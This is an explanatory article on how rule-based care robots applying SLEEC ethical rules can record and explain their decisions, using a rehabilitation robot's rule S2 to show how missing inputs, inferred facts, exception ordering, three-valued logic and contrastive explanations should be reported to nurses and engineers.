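# Explanations from rule-based robots: reporting missing context, inferred facts and triggered rules

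## How a rule-based robot reaches an ethical decision

A rule-based robot chooses between actions using if-then rules that people can read. The rules may determine the choice or only limit it. Research groups have prototyped such robots mainly for care work, including helping people dress, reminding them to eat, leading rehabilitation exercises and calling for help after a fall. Many of the rules cover things a human carer does almost without thinking, such as closing the curtains before undressing someone or asking before calling for help. Because people wrote the rules and software applied them to a list of facts, an engineer can in principle reconstruct a single decision afterwards and present it as an explanation record, a structured account of the facts, the rules and the outcome.

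### Facts, rules and chaining

A fact here is a statement that is true or false at a given moment, such as "the patient is exercising" or "the room is too warm". A rule links conditions to a result, which is either an action or another fact. The rule fires when all its conditions are true. The facts a rule needs are its inputs.

Rules can form chains, in which one rule produces a fact that another uses. Suppose the robot's camera counts six repetitions and the training plan prescribes ten. One rule infers from these numbers that the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, and another uses that fact to select encouragement.

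Software can work through such a chain in either direction. Forward chaining starts from the available facts, applies the rules whose conditions hold, adds the results to the facts and repeats until nothing new follows. Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether the robot should alert the nurse, and finds the rules that could answer it. It then checks their conditions, treating each unsettled condition as a further question. Backward chaining looks up only the facts relevant to its question, so it leaves a narrower record of what the robot took into account.

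Sometimes two rules are triggered together and require incompatible actions. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALMI, a prototype home-care robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One rule required ALMI to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another barred the call for several minutes if the person was lying on the floor and did not agree to it. If a fire had broken out soon after a fall, the robot would have been unable to follow both rules. The proposed repair shortens the ban to one minute. In other cases, designers set a priority between rules or write the priority into a single rule as exceptions.

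### Where the ethical rules come from

The rules are called SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) introduced them, along with a procedure for eliciting them, in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, because principles such as dignity or autonomy are too general for a robot to execute. They worked through the example of a robot, still under development, that helps a person dress at home.

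The procedure begins with a list of principles that matter in the setting. Townsend and colleagues start from the seven basic duties of the philosopher W. D. Ross, including benevolence and non-maleficence (not doing harm), and add principles from law, professional codes and social custom. The next step is to list what the robot can do. Each principle needs a "proxy", a concrete stand-in that one of the robot's capabilities can serve. For example, consent is a proxy for autonomy, and voice recognition lets the robot receive consent. If the robot cannot recognise emotions, nobody can write a rule that depends on them.

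This mapping leads to a preliminary rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. The rule respects the user's autonomy, but the stakeholders consulted (carers, lawyers, ethicists and users) may notice that the user could be undressed at the time. They then have to judge whether autonomy or privacy matters more in that situation. If they favour privacy, they add an exception that the robot leaves the curtains closed when the user is undressed and explains why. They then scrutinise the amended rule in the same way. A refusal might badly upset the user, so they add a further exception that the robot opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed, even if the user is undressed.

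An "unless" part like this is an exception clause. It replaces the rule's usual action when its own condition holds. It is also called a hedge clause or defeater in the literature.

Elicitation can lead designers to change the robot's hardware. Calinescu and colleagues found that the original ALMI rule on falls barred the robot from calling help for an unconscious person, because the person could not assent. Their fix needed a new condition for whether the person is responsive, and a new capability to ask whether the person is okay and detect a reply. Townsend and colleagues do not expect elicitation to produce a complete rule set, and they stop when further refinement no longer adds confidence.

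De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, a short paper on firefighting drones, that SLEEC rules express socially recognised values rather than one user's preferences or personal morality. A rule can still take a user's preference into account as a fact. For example, one rule requires a rehabilitation robot to encourage a tired patient unless the patient has expressed a wish to exercise in silence.

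### Rule S2

That rehabilitation robot comes from a longer paper by the same group. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that assists patients with diabetes through a strict diet and training programme. Rule S2 applies during training. If the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after one minute, which leaves time for a rest. Three exception clauses follow, in this order:

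- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case the robot encourages the patient;
- unless the robot has already encouraged the patient, in which case it asks through its screen how the patient is and wants to proceed;
- unless the patient has physical issues resulting from the exercises, in which case it tells the patient that the session is suspended and alerts the nurse.

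The usual action and the encouragement are meant to benefit the patient. The question on the screen is meant to protect the patient's autonomy and dignity, though it somewhat hinders the training. The call to the nurse is meant to limit harm.

The formal version by De Sanctis and colleagues follows the logic of Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, where each exception sits inside the one before it. They summarise the evaluation as running from top to bottom, with the last true clause taking priority, but this holds only if all the clauses before it are also true. C₀ is the condition that starts the rule, C₁ to Cₙ are the exceptions in order, and O₀ to Oₙ are the matching actions. Action Oᵢ follows when C₀ through Cᵢ are all true and Cᵢ₊₁ is false. The final action, Oₙ, follows only when every condition is true. For S2 this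 gives four cases.

| The patient is not exercising, and... | Action |
|---|---|
| did the expected repetitions | show the next exercise after one minute |
| did fewer repetitions; no encouragement yet | encourage |
| did fewer repetitions; encouragement given; no physical issue | ask through the screen |
| did fewer repetitions; encouragement given; physical issue | suspend the session and alert the nurse |

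The last true clause determines the robot's action only if every clause above it is also true. In an invented case, the exercise incident, a patient stops partway through a set, and the robot must encourage the patient, ask the patient a question, or call a nurse. If the patient stopped because of a painful knee and the robot has not yet offered encouragement, S2 produces encouragement. A patient who completes the set and then reports the same pain gets the next exercise.

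De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order deliberately. They argue that checking for physical issues only after encouraging the patient avoids needless interruptions and helps the robot tell low motivation from a physical problem. They also accept that the robot's ordinary control software, rather than the SLEEC rules, should handle severe physical issues. This is reasonable for a collapse, but less satisfactory for a knee that hurts but would not count as severe, because the robot doesn't alert the nurse until it has urged the patient to continue.

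Calinescu and colleagues word the order of exceptions differently. They write that once at least one exception condition is true, the robot performs the response attached to the outermost one, but they do not say that the inner conditions must also be true. Naturally read, that wording would have the robot in S2 send for the nurse whenever a patient who has stopped has a physical issue, whether or not the patient has been encouraged. Two teams could therefore start from the same English sentence and build robots that respond differently to the painful knee.

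### From sensor to action

A rule-based robot has to turn sensor readings into facts before it can apply any rules. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, found that several earlier systems used separate components for these two steps. One system monitored conversations between a person with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. Its first component turned cues such as raised voices into logical statements, and a set of rules then selected a spoken intervention or a gesture. They also noted that the published case studies either produced the facts with very simple methods or supplied them ready-made.

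In the rehabilitation scenario, a smartwatch measures heart rate, activity and glucose trends, a camera counts repetitions, and the patient can answer by voice or on the screen. A monitoring component converts the readings into the conditions the rules use. For example, a room temperature of 26 degrees Celsius or more becomes the fact that the room is too warm. An enforcer, separate from the robot's main control software, evaluates the rules when conditions change and returns the actions they require. The robot carries out these actions instead of what it had planned.

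De Sanctis and colleagues ran this arrangement through 750 simulated cases with randomly assigned conditions. The required action matched the expected one every time, with an average added delay of 76.1 milliseconds. Because the test program supplied the conditions, the result shows that the software applies the rules as written but is little evidence of whether a camera or a watch would deliver the right facts. The group also demonstrated S2 on a real humanoid robot, ARI, but without the timing constraints, so the one-minute rest was missing. They interviewed four academics who had published on SLEEC methods about the content of the rules, but no nurses or patients.

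### When a fact is absent

Software also needs a policy for missing information. Under the closed-world assumption, it treats anything it cannot establish as true as false; under the open-world assumption, it treats the same thing as unknown. With no report about pain, the closed-world value is "no pain" and the open-world value is "pain unknown". The choice can change what a robot does. Troquard and colleagues implemented the curtain rule both in classical logic and as a logic program. If the program has no line stating that the user is dressed, it treats the user as undressed, and the robot must keep the curtains closed unless another line records distress. In classical logic, the missing line leaves it unknown whether the user is dressed, so no obligation follows either way.

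### One layer, and two readers

Robots rarely run on written rules alone. Many current robots combine them with learned perception, and some with language models. ALMI has AI components for tasks including perception, speech recognition and planning. Calinescu and colleagues describe its SLEEC rules as guardrails that monitor events and constrain actions at run time, and that engineers can update without fully retraining the robot. Someone who reads the rules can see how the robot gets from facts to action, but not how a neural network got from a video image to "fewer repetitions than expected".

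Dennis and Fisher mention that people may want to inspect a machine's decisions to predict its behaviour, diagnose its errors or have it justify its choices. They add that people may tolerate a strange route from a satellite navigation system without an explanation, but are less likely to accept an unexplained breach of their privacy. The most important readers of a care robot's explanations are the engineer who must repair the robot and the caregiver who must act on its decision.

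Suppose that in the exercise incident the robot encouraged a patient who was in pain. The engineer has to find which part to change. Perhaps the speech recogniser missed a complaint, or the complaint arrived but never became a fact, or every component worked but the clauses were in the wrong order. To tell these apart, the engineer needs exact values, times and rule versions, and can spend an afternoon studying them. A nurse who walks in has only a minute or two while looking after the patient. The nurse needs to know whether the patient is hurt, whether the robot had any information about pain when it acted, and whether to stop the session. A log of rule identifiers and true-or-false values is of little use for that. If the nurse learns that the robot had no information about pain, the obvious next step is to ask the patient, while the engineer still has to find out why the information never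 arrived.

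## What the explanation of a decision should contain

An engineer and a nurse can both use the same explanation record if it contains enough detail. In the exercise incident, the training plan prescribes ten repetitions, but the patient stops after seven. The robot encourages the patient, who doesn't resume or reply. The smartwatch has lost its connection, so the robot has no readings that could indicate a physical problem. The robot then uses the screen to ask how the patient is and how they want to proceed.

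The table is a complete record of that last decision. Rule S2 and its principles come from De Sanctis and colleagues. The readings, times, version number and contacts are fictional.

| Field | Question | Entry for the exercise incident (constructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What did the robot do, and when? | Asked through the screen how the patient is and wants to proceed, 10:42:10 |
| Alternatives | What else could it have done? | Show the next exercise; encourage; suspend the session and alert the nurse |
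| Inputs | Which facts did it have, from where and from when? | Exercising: no (camera, 10:42:09). Repetitions done: 7 (camera, 10:41:32). Repetitions prescribed: 10 (training plan, 10:30:00). Already encouraged: yes, once (robot's log, 10:41:40) |
| Missing inputs | Which facts did it lack, and what did it assume? | Physical issue: unknown. Smartwatch disconnected since 10:38:52; no reply from the patient since 10:41:40. Assumed: no physical issue. Decisive: yes |
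| Inferred facts | Which facts did it derive, and how? | Not exercising, and 7 repetitions (motion recognition). Fewer repetitions than expected (7 is less than 10). No physical issue (default) |
| Rules | Which rules fired, which parts did others override, and which could the robot not evaluate? | Fired: S2, with the exception for a patient already encouraged. Overridden: next exercise; encouragement. Not evaluable: exception for physical issues |
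| Principles | What is the chosen action meant to protect? | The patient's autonomy and dignity, at some cost to the benefit of training |
| Rule-set version | Which rules was the robot running? | Version 1.4, loaded 2 March, 08:00 |
| Contact | Who can help? | Patient: nurse on duty. Robot: administrator. Rules: rule-set owner |

### What each field is for

The record lists alternatives because a nurse who learns only that the robot asked the patient a question cannot tell that, under the same rule, it might have called her instead. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, distinguish a robot's options, the operations open to it at a given moment, from its action, the option it carries out. Their example is a hospital robot that can answer a patient's request or recharge its battery. For S2, the alternatives are the other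 three actions in the rule. The robot would have taken one of them if the facts had been different, though it did not weigh them against one another as a person might.

An explanation needs to give the source and time of each input as well as its value. Calinescu and colleagues note that a rule about temperature does not require designers to fit a thermometer if the robot can get the information another way. If the temperature is wrong, an engineer has to know which device or service supplied it. The time matters in S2 because the rule depends on whether the patient has already had encouragement but sets no time limit. Encouragement half a minute ago and encouragement at the start of the session would both satisfy the clause, though a nurse might well think only the recent one relevant.

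It is easy to lose track of which inputs were missing. De Sanctis and colleagues' model declares the conditions of S2 as Boolean (true or false). A disconnected watch provides neither value, so the software has to fill one in before the rule can run. If it fills in "false", a patient with no physical issue looks the same as a patient whom nobody has checked. The record distinguishes the two cases by listing the gap, its cause and the assumed value. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, adopt a definition of self-understanding with a similar requirement, that a system explicitly represent what is incomplete in its own knowledge. The entry also marks the gap as decisive, which software can establish by trying each possible value.

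An inferred fact can also be an input, so the repetition count appears in both fields. Motion-recognition software produces the count and can get it wrong, and "fewer repetitions than expected" comes from comparing the count with the plan. Without a separate field for inferences, an estimate would look as reliable as a direct reading. The problem is worse when the curtain rule makes an exception for a "highly distressed" user, because no sensor measures distress directly. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) also uses this exception. A robot would have to estimate distress, perhaps from the person's voice, and reviewers would want to know how it did so.

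The rules field has a category for conditions the robot could not evaluate. If the record instead listed the exception for physical issues as "not triggered", a reader would reasonably conclude that the robot had looked for a physical issue and found none.

The principles behind a rule help a reader who disagrees with the robot's action see what its designers wanted to protect. These principles are the designers' interpretation and can be contested. De Sanctis and colleagues asked their four experts about a rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent, which they had linked to autonomy. Two experts agreed, but another argued that the refusal reflected a legal requirement, and the group changed the label to privacy. The fourth expert pointed out that the rule affects both the patient and the person asking for the data, so the table of rules now identifies whom each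 principle concerns. Changing the label did not change the robot's behaviour.

The version number lets an investigator apply the rules that were in force at the time. In De Sanctis and colleagues' system, an administrator can load a new set of rules while the robot is running. An investigator who applied ALMI's revised rule on falls to a fall before the revision could reach the wrong conclusion about what the robot should have done.

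The last field exists because no single person can deal with everything in the record. De Sanctis and colleagues have experts write and refine the rules, and an administrator configure the system and inspect its logs. Neither the experts nor the administrator can examine a painful knee, so the nurse on duty comes first in the constructed record.

### Why this action and not another

The case for listing alternatives rests on research into how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concludes that people usually want to know why something happened instead of something else they had in mind. Philosophers call the event that happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. A contrastive explanation addresses the difference between them.

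People often don't state the foil. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the asker expected her to leave it closed, but a poor one if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well.

"Why did the robot ask the patient?" is ambiguous in the same way. A physiotherapist who expected the next exercise needs to know that the patient did only seven of the ten repetitions. A relative who expected more encouragement needs to know that the robot had already given some. A nurse who expected a call needs to know that the robot had no information about a physical issue and assumed there was none.

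Because the rule is nested, a single condition is enough to explain why the robot did not take a different action. The robot takes action Oᵢ when Cᵢ₊₁ is the first false condition in the rule. If the other action, Oⱼ, comes earlier in the rule, the robot did not take it because Cⱼ₊₁ was true. If Oⱼ comes later, the reason is that Cᵢ₊₁ was false.

In the exercise incident, the robot chose O₂, the question on the screen. The nurse expected O₃, the call, so the answer she receives is that C₃, the physical issue, was false. That answer would mislead her badly unless it also included the entry for missing inputs, because C₃ was only assumed to be false.

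Contrastive explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones, which give the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that the distinction blurs when there are only two possible outcomes, but S2 has four. Changing only the repetition count, only the earlier encouragement or only the physical issue would each have led to a different action. The foil shows which of these changes the reader cares about.

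Some questions compare two occasions or two people. Miller reports a classification by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that includes both kinds. A patient might ask why the robot offered encouragement a moment ago but is asking a question now. A nurse might ask why it called her to one patient and not to another. Answering these questions requires two records with the same fields, which is a good reason to use one fixed format for all components.

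The contrastive account has critics. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive, and thinks traditional theories could accommodate them even if they were. Van Bouwel and Weber also reject the idea that every question has a hidden foil. They think people sometimes ask out of curiosity and want an unbroken causal account. Even so, Miller cites user studies in which people often asked "why not" questions about software that adapts to its surroundings. Many readers ask contrastive questions, which is reason enough for the record to answer them. Those who want the whole account, as an investigator might, can use the other fields.

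### A few causes out of many

Readers also want the explanation to be selective. Miller describes a diagram that the psychologist Denis Hilton made of a story about a fatal car accident. The story was only a few paragraphs long, but the diagram shows more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant. People choose only one or two when they explain such an accident. They tend to choose causes that separate the fact from the foil and causes that were abnormal. Faulty seals seem a better explanation of the 1986 explosion of the Challenger space shuttle than oxygen in the atmosphere, because oxygen is present at every launch.

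By those criteria, the nurse's explanation should mention the disconnected watch and the patient's silence. It can leave out the prescribed ten repetitions, which are part of every such session.

Giving only some of the reasons can also distort an explanation. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read about a man who came home late and found his wife unconscious; she later died. A stop at a bar and three events outside his control had delayed him. Participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar when asked which event they would undo. If people read explanations from robots in the same way, "the patient did not answer" could make the patient seem responsible for the missing call, even though the watch had also failed. A short explanation of the incident should therefore give both reasons.

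These experiments concerned stories about people and physical events, so they are indirect evidence about robots. Miller's case for applying them relies partly on an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and will expect the same kind of explanation from them as they do from people. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) applies the same ideas to systems that plan their actions. The foil can then be any plan the person expected the robot to follow, and the explanation includes only the details relevant to that mistaken expectation.

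### Log, explanation and justification

A log lists what happened. For the exercise incident, it might contain the encouragement at 10:41:40 and the question at 10:42:10. An explanation gives the reasons the robot chose the question, and a justification gives reasons for thinking the choice was right.

Writers often use "explanation" and "justification" interchangeably. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), for instance, defines an explanation as "a justification or reason for a belief or action". Miller distinguishes the two, using an earlier definition under which a justification need not describe how the system actually reached its decision. He also argues that showing a chain of causes is not the same as explaining, because most lay users could not interpret it.

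Published care rules differ in whether the robot must give a reason. When S2 suspends a session, the robot only has to tell the patient that the session has stopped, though De Sanctis and colleagues count this notice towards explainability. The curtain rule requires the robot to give its reason for refusing.

Confusing an explanation with a justification can do harm. Suppose the robot tells the nurse that it asked the patient first out of respect for the patient's autonomy. That was the intention behind the rule, but the robot chose the question because the patient had done too few repetitions, had already received encouragement and was assumed to have no physical issue. A nurse who hears only about autonomy does not learn that the watch is disconnected. Miller observes that a system that aims to win trust might sometimes benefit from giving a less likely but more convincing explanation.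 In a care setting this would be a poor choice, since the nurse needs the actual reasons to decide what to do next.

An explanation can also stay the same while the justification changes. Baum and colleagues treat moral principles as objective, meaning that they determine what a robot ought to do regardless of the information it has. Suppose the nurse arrives and finds that the patient has injured a knee. Given the injury, S2 would have required a call, so on this view the robot did the wrong thing. The explanation is still correct, because the robot didn't know about the injury and assumed there was none. Someone might argue that the robot acted reasonably on what it knew, but they would also have to defend that assumption. The record contains the facts needed for that argument, but those facts cannot settle it.

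### One record or several explanations

Designers can keep one full record and generate a different view of it for each reader, or build a separate explanation for each reader from the start.

*Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (2025) describes a working version of the single-record design. The robot keeps a causal log, a table in which each row contains an event, its time, its direct causes and links to the earlier rows where those causes arose. In one example row, the robot started a menu session with a person called Jose because it had detected him and two conditions, concerning his menu and therapy time, were false. When someone asks a question, a recogniser identifies the event and predicts the person's role from the wording. The software then builds a basic explanation from the logged causes, and a language model rewords it for that role and question. Half of the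 500 questions used to train the recogniser came from real users at a retirement home in Málaga, and the rest were generated variations.

Experts and 30 participants compared explanations made from different combinations of information. They preferred explanations that used the causes, the person's role and the question, followed by those that used only the causes and role. This supports tailoring explanations, but it measures which text people liked, and a nurse could like an explanation that leads her to the wrong action. The rows also have no place for alternatives, so they could not by themselves show why the robot had not called a nurse.

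A shared record lets all readers trace their explanations to the same facts. If the nurse's version is wrong, an engineer can find out whether the error came from the record or the rewording. An unanticipated reader, such as an investigator, can get a new view months later. However, the robot has to capture everything any reader might need, including details that most of them will never see.

Separate explanations can suit their readers better than one shared explanation. *Understandable Robots* (Kumar, 2021), a doctoral research proposal, suggests that rescue work calls for fast explanations and surgery for accurate ones, while a robot talking with an older adult may have time for a long one. *Towards Transparent Ethical AI* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2025) recommends detailed information for designers and simple explanations for end users. Neither offers experimental evidence about which design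 works better. A team could also build a brief explanation for nurses sooner than a full record.

Separate explanations can become inconsistent. After an update to the rules, the engineer's trace might show "physical issue unknown" while the nurse still reads, in text from an older template, that the patient has no physical problem. For rules as compact as S2, one record with several views seems better, provided that the views only select and reword what is in it. Even the shortest view should include any decisive missing input. Farooq and Iqbal warn that oversimplified explanations can give people misplaced confidence, as leaving out the disconnected watch would.

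They also warn that detailed explanations can expose private information. The record of the exercise incident contains training data, and its field for physical issues could contain medical data. Another of De Sanctis and colleagues' rules, S3, forbids the robot to share either kind with someone who lacks authorisation, or without the patient's consent. A visitor who asks why the patient has stopped exercising may therefore not be allowed to see any of the record, but S3 requires the robot to explain why it is withholding the data.

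## Reporting missing information

Software can report missing information only if it has a list of what should be there. In a rule-based robot, the rules supply that list because their conditions name the inputs. Just before a decision, the software can check that each input to the relevant rules has a value, that the value is recent and reliable enough, and that the robot has permission to use it. Any input that fails a check goes into the missing-inputs field with the reason. An input that nobody thought to model never appears there, since no rule mentions it.

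Missing information is harder to detect when a component sends messages only for certain events. For example, a speech recogniser that reports only a patient's complaints sends nothing if the patient is comfortable or if the microphone is broken. Engineers can distinguish the two cases by having the component send a regular "still working" signal, with a timer that marks the input as missing when the signal stops. The design by De Sanctis and colleagues would need such a timer because its monitoring component triggers the enforcer when conditions change. If a watch stopped sending readings, no condition would change, so without a timer the system would keep using the last reading.

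### Why an input is missing

The record should give the reason for a gap because the reason affects what people do next. The table shows five possibilities for S2's last condition, a physical issue resulting from the exercises. The examples are invented.

| Reason | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Never collected | The patient wears no watch, and the robot has not asked about pain | Ask the patient |
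| Out of date | The last heart-rate reading is from before the patient stopped | Reconnect the watch |
| Below the confidence threshold | The speech recogniser gives "my knee hurts" a score of 0.55, and the robot accepts only 0.70 or more | Ask the patient to repeat it |
| Withheld for privacy | The patient has declined to share health data | Respect the choice, and ask only what the patient is willing to answer |
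| Not applicable | The patient has not exercised today, so exercise cannot have caused an issue | None |

Two of these reasons apply in the exercise incident. The watch disconnected 2 minutes and 40 seconds before the camera's final count, so its readings are out of date. The robot never collected a report from the patient, who has not replied since the encouragement.

Software often turns a score into a yes or no, which can hide low confidence. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* describes a method that decides whether someone is dressed by adding up scores for the garments they are wearing. A person in one sock and a hat scores 0.12 + 0.11 = 0.23, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so the system classes them as undressed. That is sensible for a measure of how dressed someone is, but the score does not measure how well the camera can see. If a door hides everything except the hat, the same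 arithmetic gives "undressed" when the answer should be "unknown". A robot needs a separate measure of certainty, with a middle range in which it reports neither yes nor no.

If a patient withholds data and the record marks it only as "unavailable", someone may try to repair a watch that works. But naming the missing item can reveal something private. The standards body OASIS faced this problem with XACML, a language for rules about who may access which data. A 2002 message to its committee, *Mising Attributes*, lets the system name the missing item in its result or withhold the name for security reasons. A care robot could similarly name the item for the nurse and tell a visitor only that some information was missing.

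Patients can also withhold information strategically. If the robot treats every missing value as "no physical issue", a patient who dislikes being fussed over may discover that taking off the watch makes the robot less likely to call the nurse.

The record should mention an input that does not apply, even though it isn't strictly missing, so that nobody goes looking for it. In their work on access control, Crampton and Morisset distinguish a policy that does not apply to a request from one whose applicability the system cannot evaluate. For S2, "the patient has not exercised" rules out an exercise injury, while "the robot cannot tell whether the patient has exercised" leaves the possibility open.

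### Unknown is not the same as false

Many rule engines do not make this distinction. Logic programs commonly use negation as failure, in which "not X" counts as true whenever the program cannot prove X. The curtain program by Troquard and colleagues works this way. A version of S2 written in the same style would infer from the lack of a recorded physical issue that there was none, and would ask the patient a question. Its trace would not show that the information was missing.

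An engineer can avoid this while keeping the logic program by storing "no physical issue" as a separate fact that only a check can add. If the program contains neither that fact nor its opposite, the value is unknown.

Three-valued logic builds the same distinction into the evaluation. Each condition is true, false or unknown. Two conditions A and B, in either order, combine under "and" and "or" as follows.

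| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| false | false | false | false |
| false | unknown | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The negation of "unknown" is also "unknown". An "and" is false if any of its conditions is false, and an "or" is true if any of its conditions is true, even when other conditions are unknown. Some missing information therefore doesn't affect the result. The rest makes the result "unknown", and the software can report what is missing.

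A proposal sent to the XACML committee at OASIS in 2002 describes "or" in this way. It also lets the engine stop at the first true condition, because fetching information can take a long time. If the engine stopped before it reached a condition, the record should mark that condition as unchecked, since its value might have been missing too.

Designers can handle missing information differently for different conditions. According to OASIS's *New Issue#83*, a message correcting an error in the XACML specification, a missing item in XACML normally produces an empty value, but not if the rule's author has marked it "MustBePresent". A designer could mark the physical-issue condition in S2 in a similar way and leave conditions unmarked where a wrong guess would do little harm.

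### Gaps that change the action

When the robot decides in the exercise incident, the first three conditions of S2 are true and the fourth, a physical issue, is unknown. The rule's last two actions both depend on the fourth condition, so three-valued logic gives "unknown" for each:

- ask: true and true and true and not unknown = unknown;
- suspend the session and alert the nurse: true and true and true and unknown = unknown.

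The next step is to try both possible values of the missing input. The input determines the robot's action, because the robot asks the patient if the value is "no physical issue" but suspends the session and alerts the nurse if it is "physical issue".

Suppose the watch disconnects while the patient is still exercising. The first condition of S2 is false, so every "and" in the rule is false whatever the patient's physical condition, and the missing data doesn't change what S2 requires. Nor does it matter if the patient stops after completing all ten repetitions, because the second condition is then false and the robot shows the next exercise either way.

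Missing information is "not decisive" if the rules would have produced the same action with it. It can still matter to a nurse, who may want to know at once that a patient's watch is off.

### Several gaps at once

Suppose the robot also restarts in the middle of the session and loses its log, so it has no record of whether it encouraged the patient. The watch is still disconnected. The two unknown yes-or-no inputs give four possible combinations, or completions.

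| Already encouraged? | Physical issue? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | encourage |
| no | yes | encourage |
| yes | no | ask through the screen |
| yes | yes | suspend the session and alert the nurse |

If the robot assumes "no" for both, it encourages the patient. A reliable test for decisive gaps has to change these assumptions together as well as one at a time. Changing only the first would lead to a question, but changing only the second would still lead to encouragement. Testing one assumption at a time would therefore wrongly class the physical issue as harmless, as the last row shows.

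With *k* unknown yes-or-no inputs there are up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> completions. Ten unknowns give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. De Sanctis and colleagues' rule engine took 1.68 milliseconds on average to evaluate the nine rehabilitation rules once. At that speed, trying every completion would take about 1.7 seconds for ten unknowns and about half an hour for twenty. (Some combinations are impossible, such as a patient who is exercising and asleep, so the real number is often lower.)

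A nested rule such as S2 rarely requires the software to check every completion. The software can find all the possible outcomes in one pass by reading the conditions from top to bottom and stopping at the first one known to be false, because nothing below that point can affect the action. If all the actions in the rule differ, each unknown condition above that point is decisive in some completion, and *m* such conditions give exactly *m* + 1 possible outcomes. Even when all four conditions of S2 are unknown, the 16 completions produce only five outcomes, namely the four actions and no action.

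Three-valued logic can report too many gaps when rules share conditions or actions. Suppose the user has asked for the curtains to be opened and is highly distressed, but the robot cannot tell whether the user is dressed. Under the curtain rule, the robot should open the curtains if the user is dressed, or if the user is undressed and highly distressed. Three-valued logic treats each condition as unknown, so it also treats the combination as unknown. Yet the robot should open the curtains whether or not the user is dressed, so the missing information does not affect what it should do.

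Classical logic handles this correctly because it considers the cases together. The software can check whether the known facts and the rules entail an action, meaning that the action follows whatever the missing facts turn out to be. Troquard and colleagues point out that off-the-shelf SAT solvers, programs that search for a combination of true and false values satisfying a formula, can do this. They also prove that deciding entailment for SLEEC rules is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every rule set. But a solver can rule out large groups of possible values for the missing facts without listing them, and the nine rehabilitation rules are a small problem.

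The record should list decisive gaps first. Within a nested rule, the earliest gap should come first, because the missing value determines whether the later ones matter. For the restarted robot, the first entry should be whether the patient has had any encouragement. If the patient has had none, S2 calls for encouragement whatever the watch would have shown. The remaining gaps can go further down, where an engineer can find them without a nurse having to read them.

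### Missing evidence before a session

Some missing inputs are documents. In *Normative-Aware Ontology for Assistive Robotics*, presented at a workshop in December 2025, Borboni, Pedrazzi and Zanoletti (2026) propose a system that checks whether a robot may carry out a planned activity. Their example is home rehabilitation after a stroke, under Italian and EU rules. The system ranks its constraints in seven levels, from binding law down to the rules of the individual device, and higher levels override lower ones.

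The check has three steps, each using a different language from the family of web standards for structured knowledge:

1. OWL, a language for defining categories and the relations between them, classifies the planned activity and checks the description for contradictions. It works under the open-world assumption, so it does not infer a violation merely because information is absent.
2. SHACL, a language for checking whether data has a required form, looks for the evidence that this kind of activity needs. It treats absent evidence as a failure and returns either a violation or a warning.
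3. SWRL, a rule language, takes that result and blocks the activity, permits it, or permits it with extra measures.

In one scenario, a caregiver is due to run a session without a therapist. OWL classifies the session as requiring video. A SHACL check finds no consent to video for this purpose. The SWRL rules then infer a breach of a data-protection constraint that outranks the clinical workflow, and they prohibit the session. The explanation given is that a binding legal constraint overrode the session protocol because the scope of consent was insufficient.

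In another scenario, the system needs evidence that the equipment for a caregiver-operated task is usable, including instructions, an assessment of their readability and records of the caregiver's competence. Some of this evidence is missing, but SHACL returns only a warning, and the SWRL rules permit the task with a mitigation such as a guided tutorial.

The design treats missing information as "unknown" while the system identifies the type of activity, and as "no" only where someone has decided that evidence is compulsory. This is better than applying one assumption everywhere. "No" is also the right default for consent, since a robot should not film someone merely because nobody has recorded an objection. The explanation in the video scenario is less satisfactory, because "insufficient consent" could mean that the patient refused, that the consent has expired or that nobody asked. If the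 caregiver knows that nobody asked, they can ask the patient and perhaps start the session five minutes later, whereas they should leave the matter alone if the patient has refused.

The method would also need a change before it could handle the exercise incident. In the scenarios, the severity of a gap depends on the kind of evidence that is missing, but the importance of a disconnected watch changes during the session. It might deserve a warning while the patient is exercising, but it becomes decisive once the patient has stopped early and received encouragement. Borboni and colleagues have the system repeat its checks whenever relevant data changes, so a designer could add the current state of the session to the test for severity.

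The scenarios are illustrations, and the group has not tried the system with patients or caregivers or in a real home. They acknowledge that incomplete or delayed evidence is still hard to handle.

### Ask, assume or hand over

Once the robot has found a decisive gap, it can ask for the missing information, act on a default value, or hand the decision to a person.

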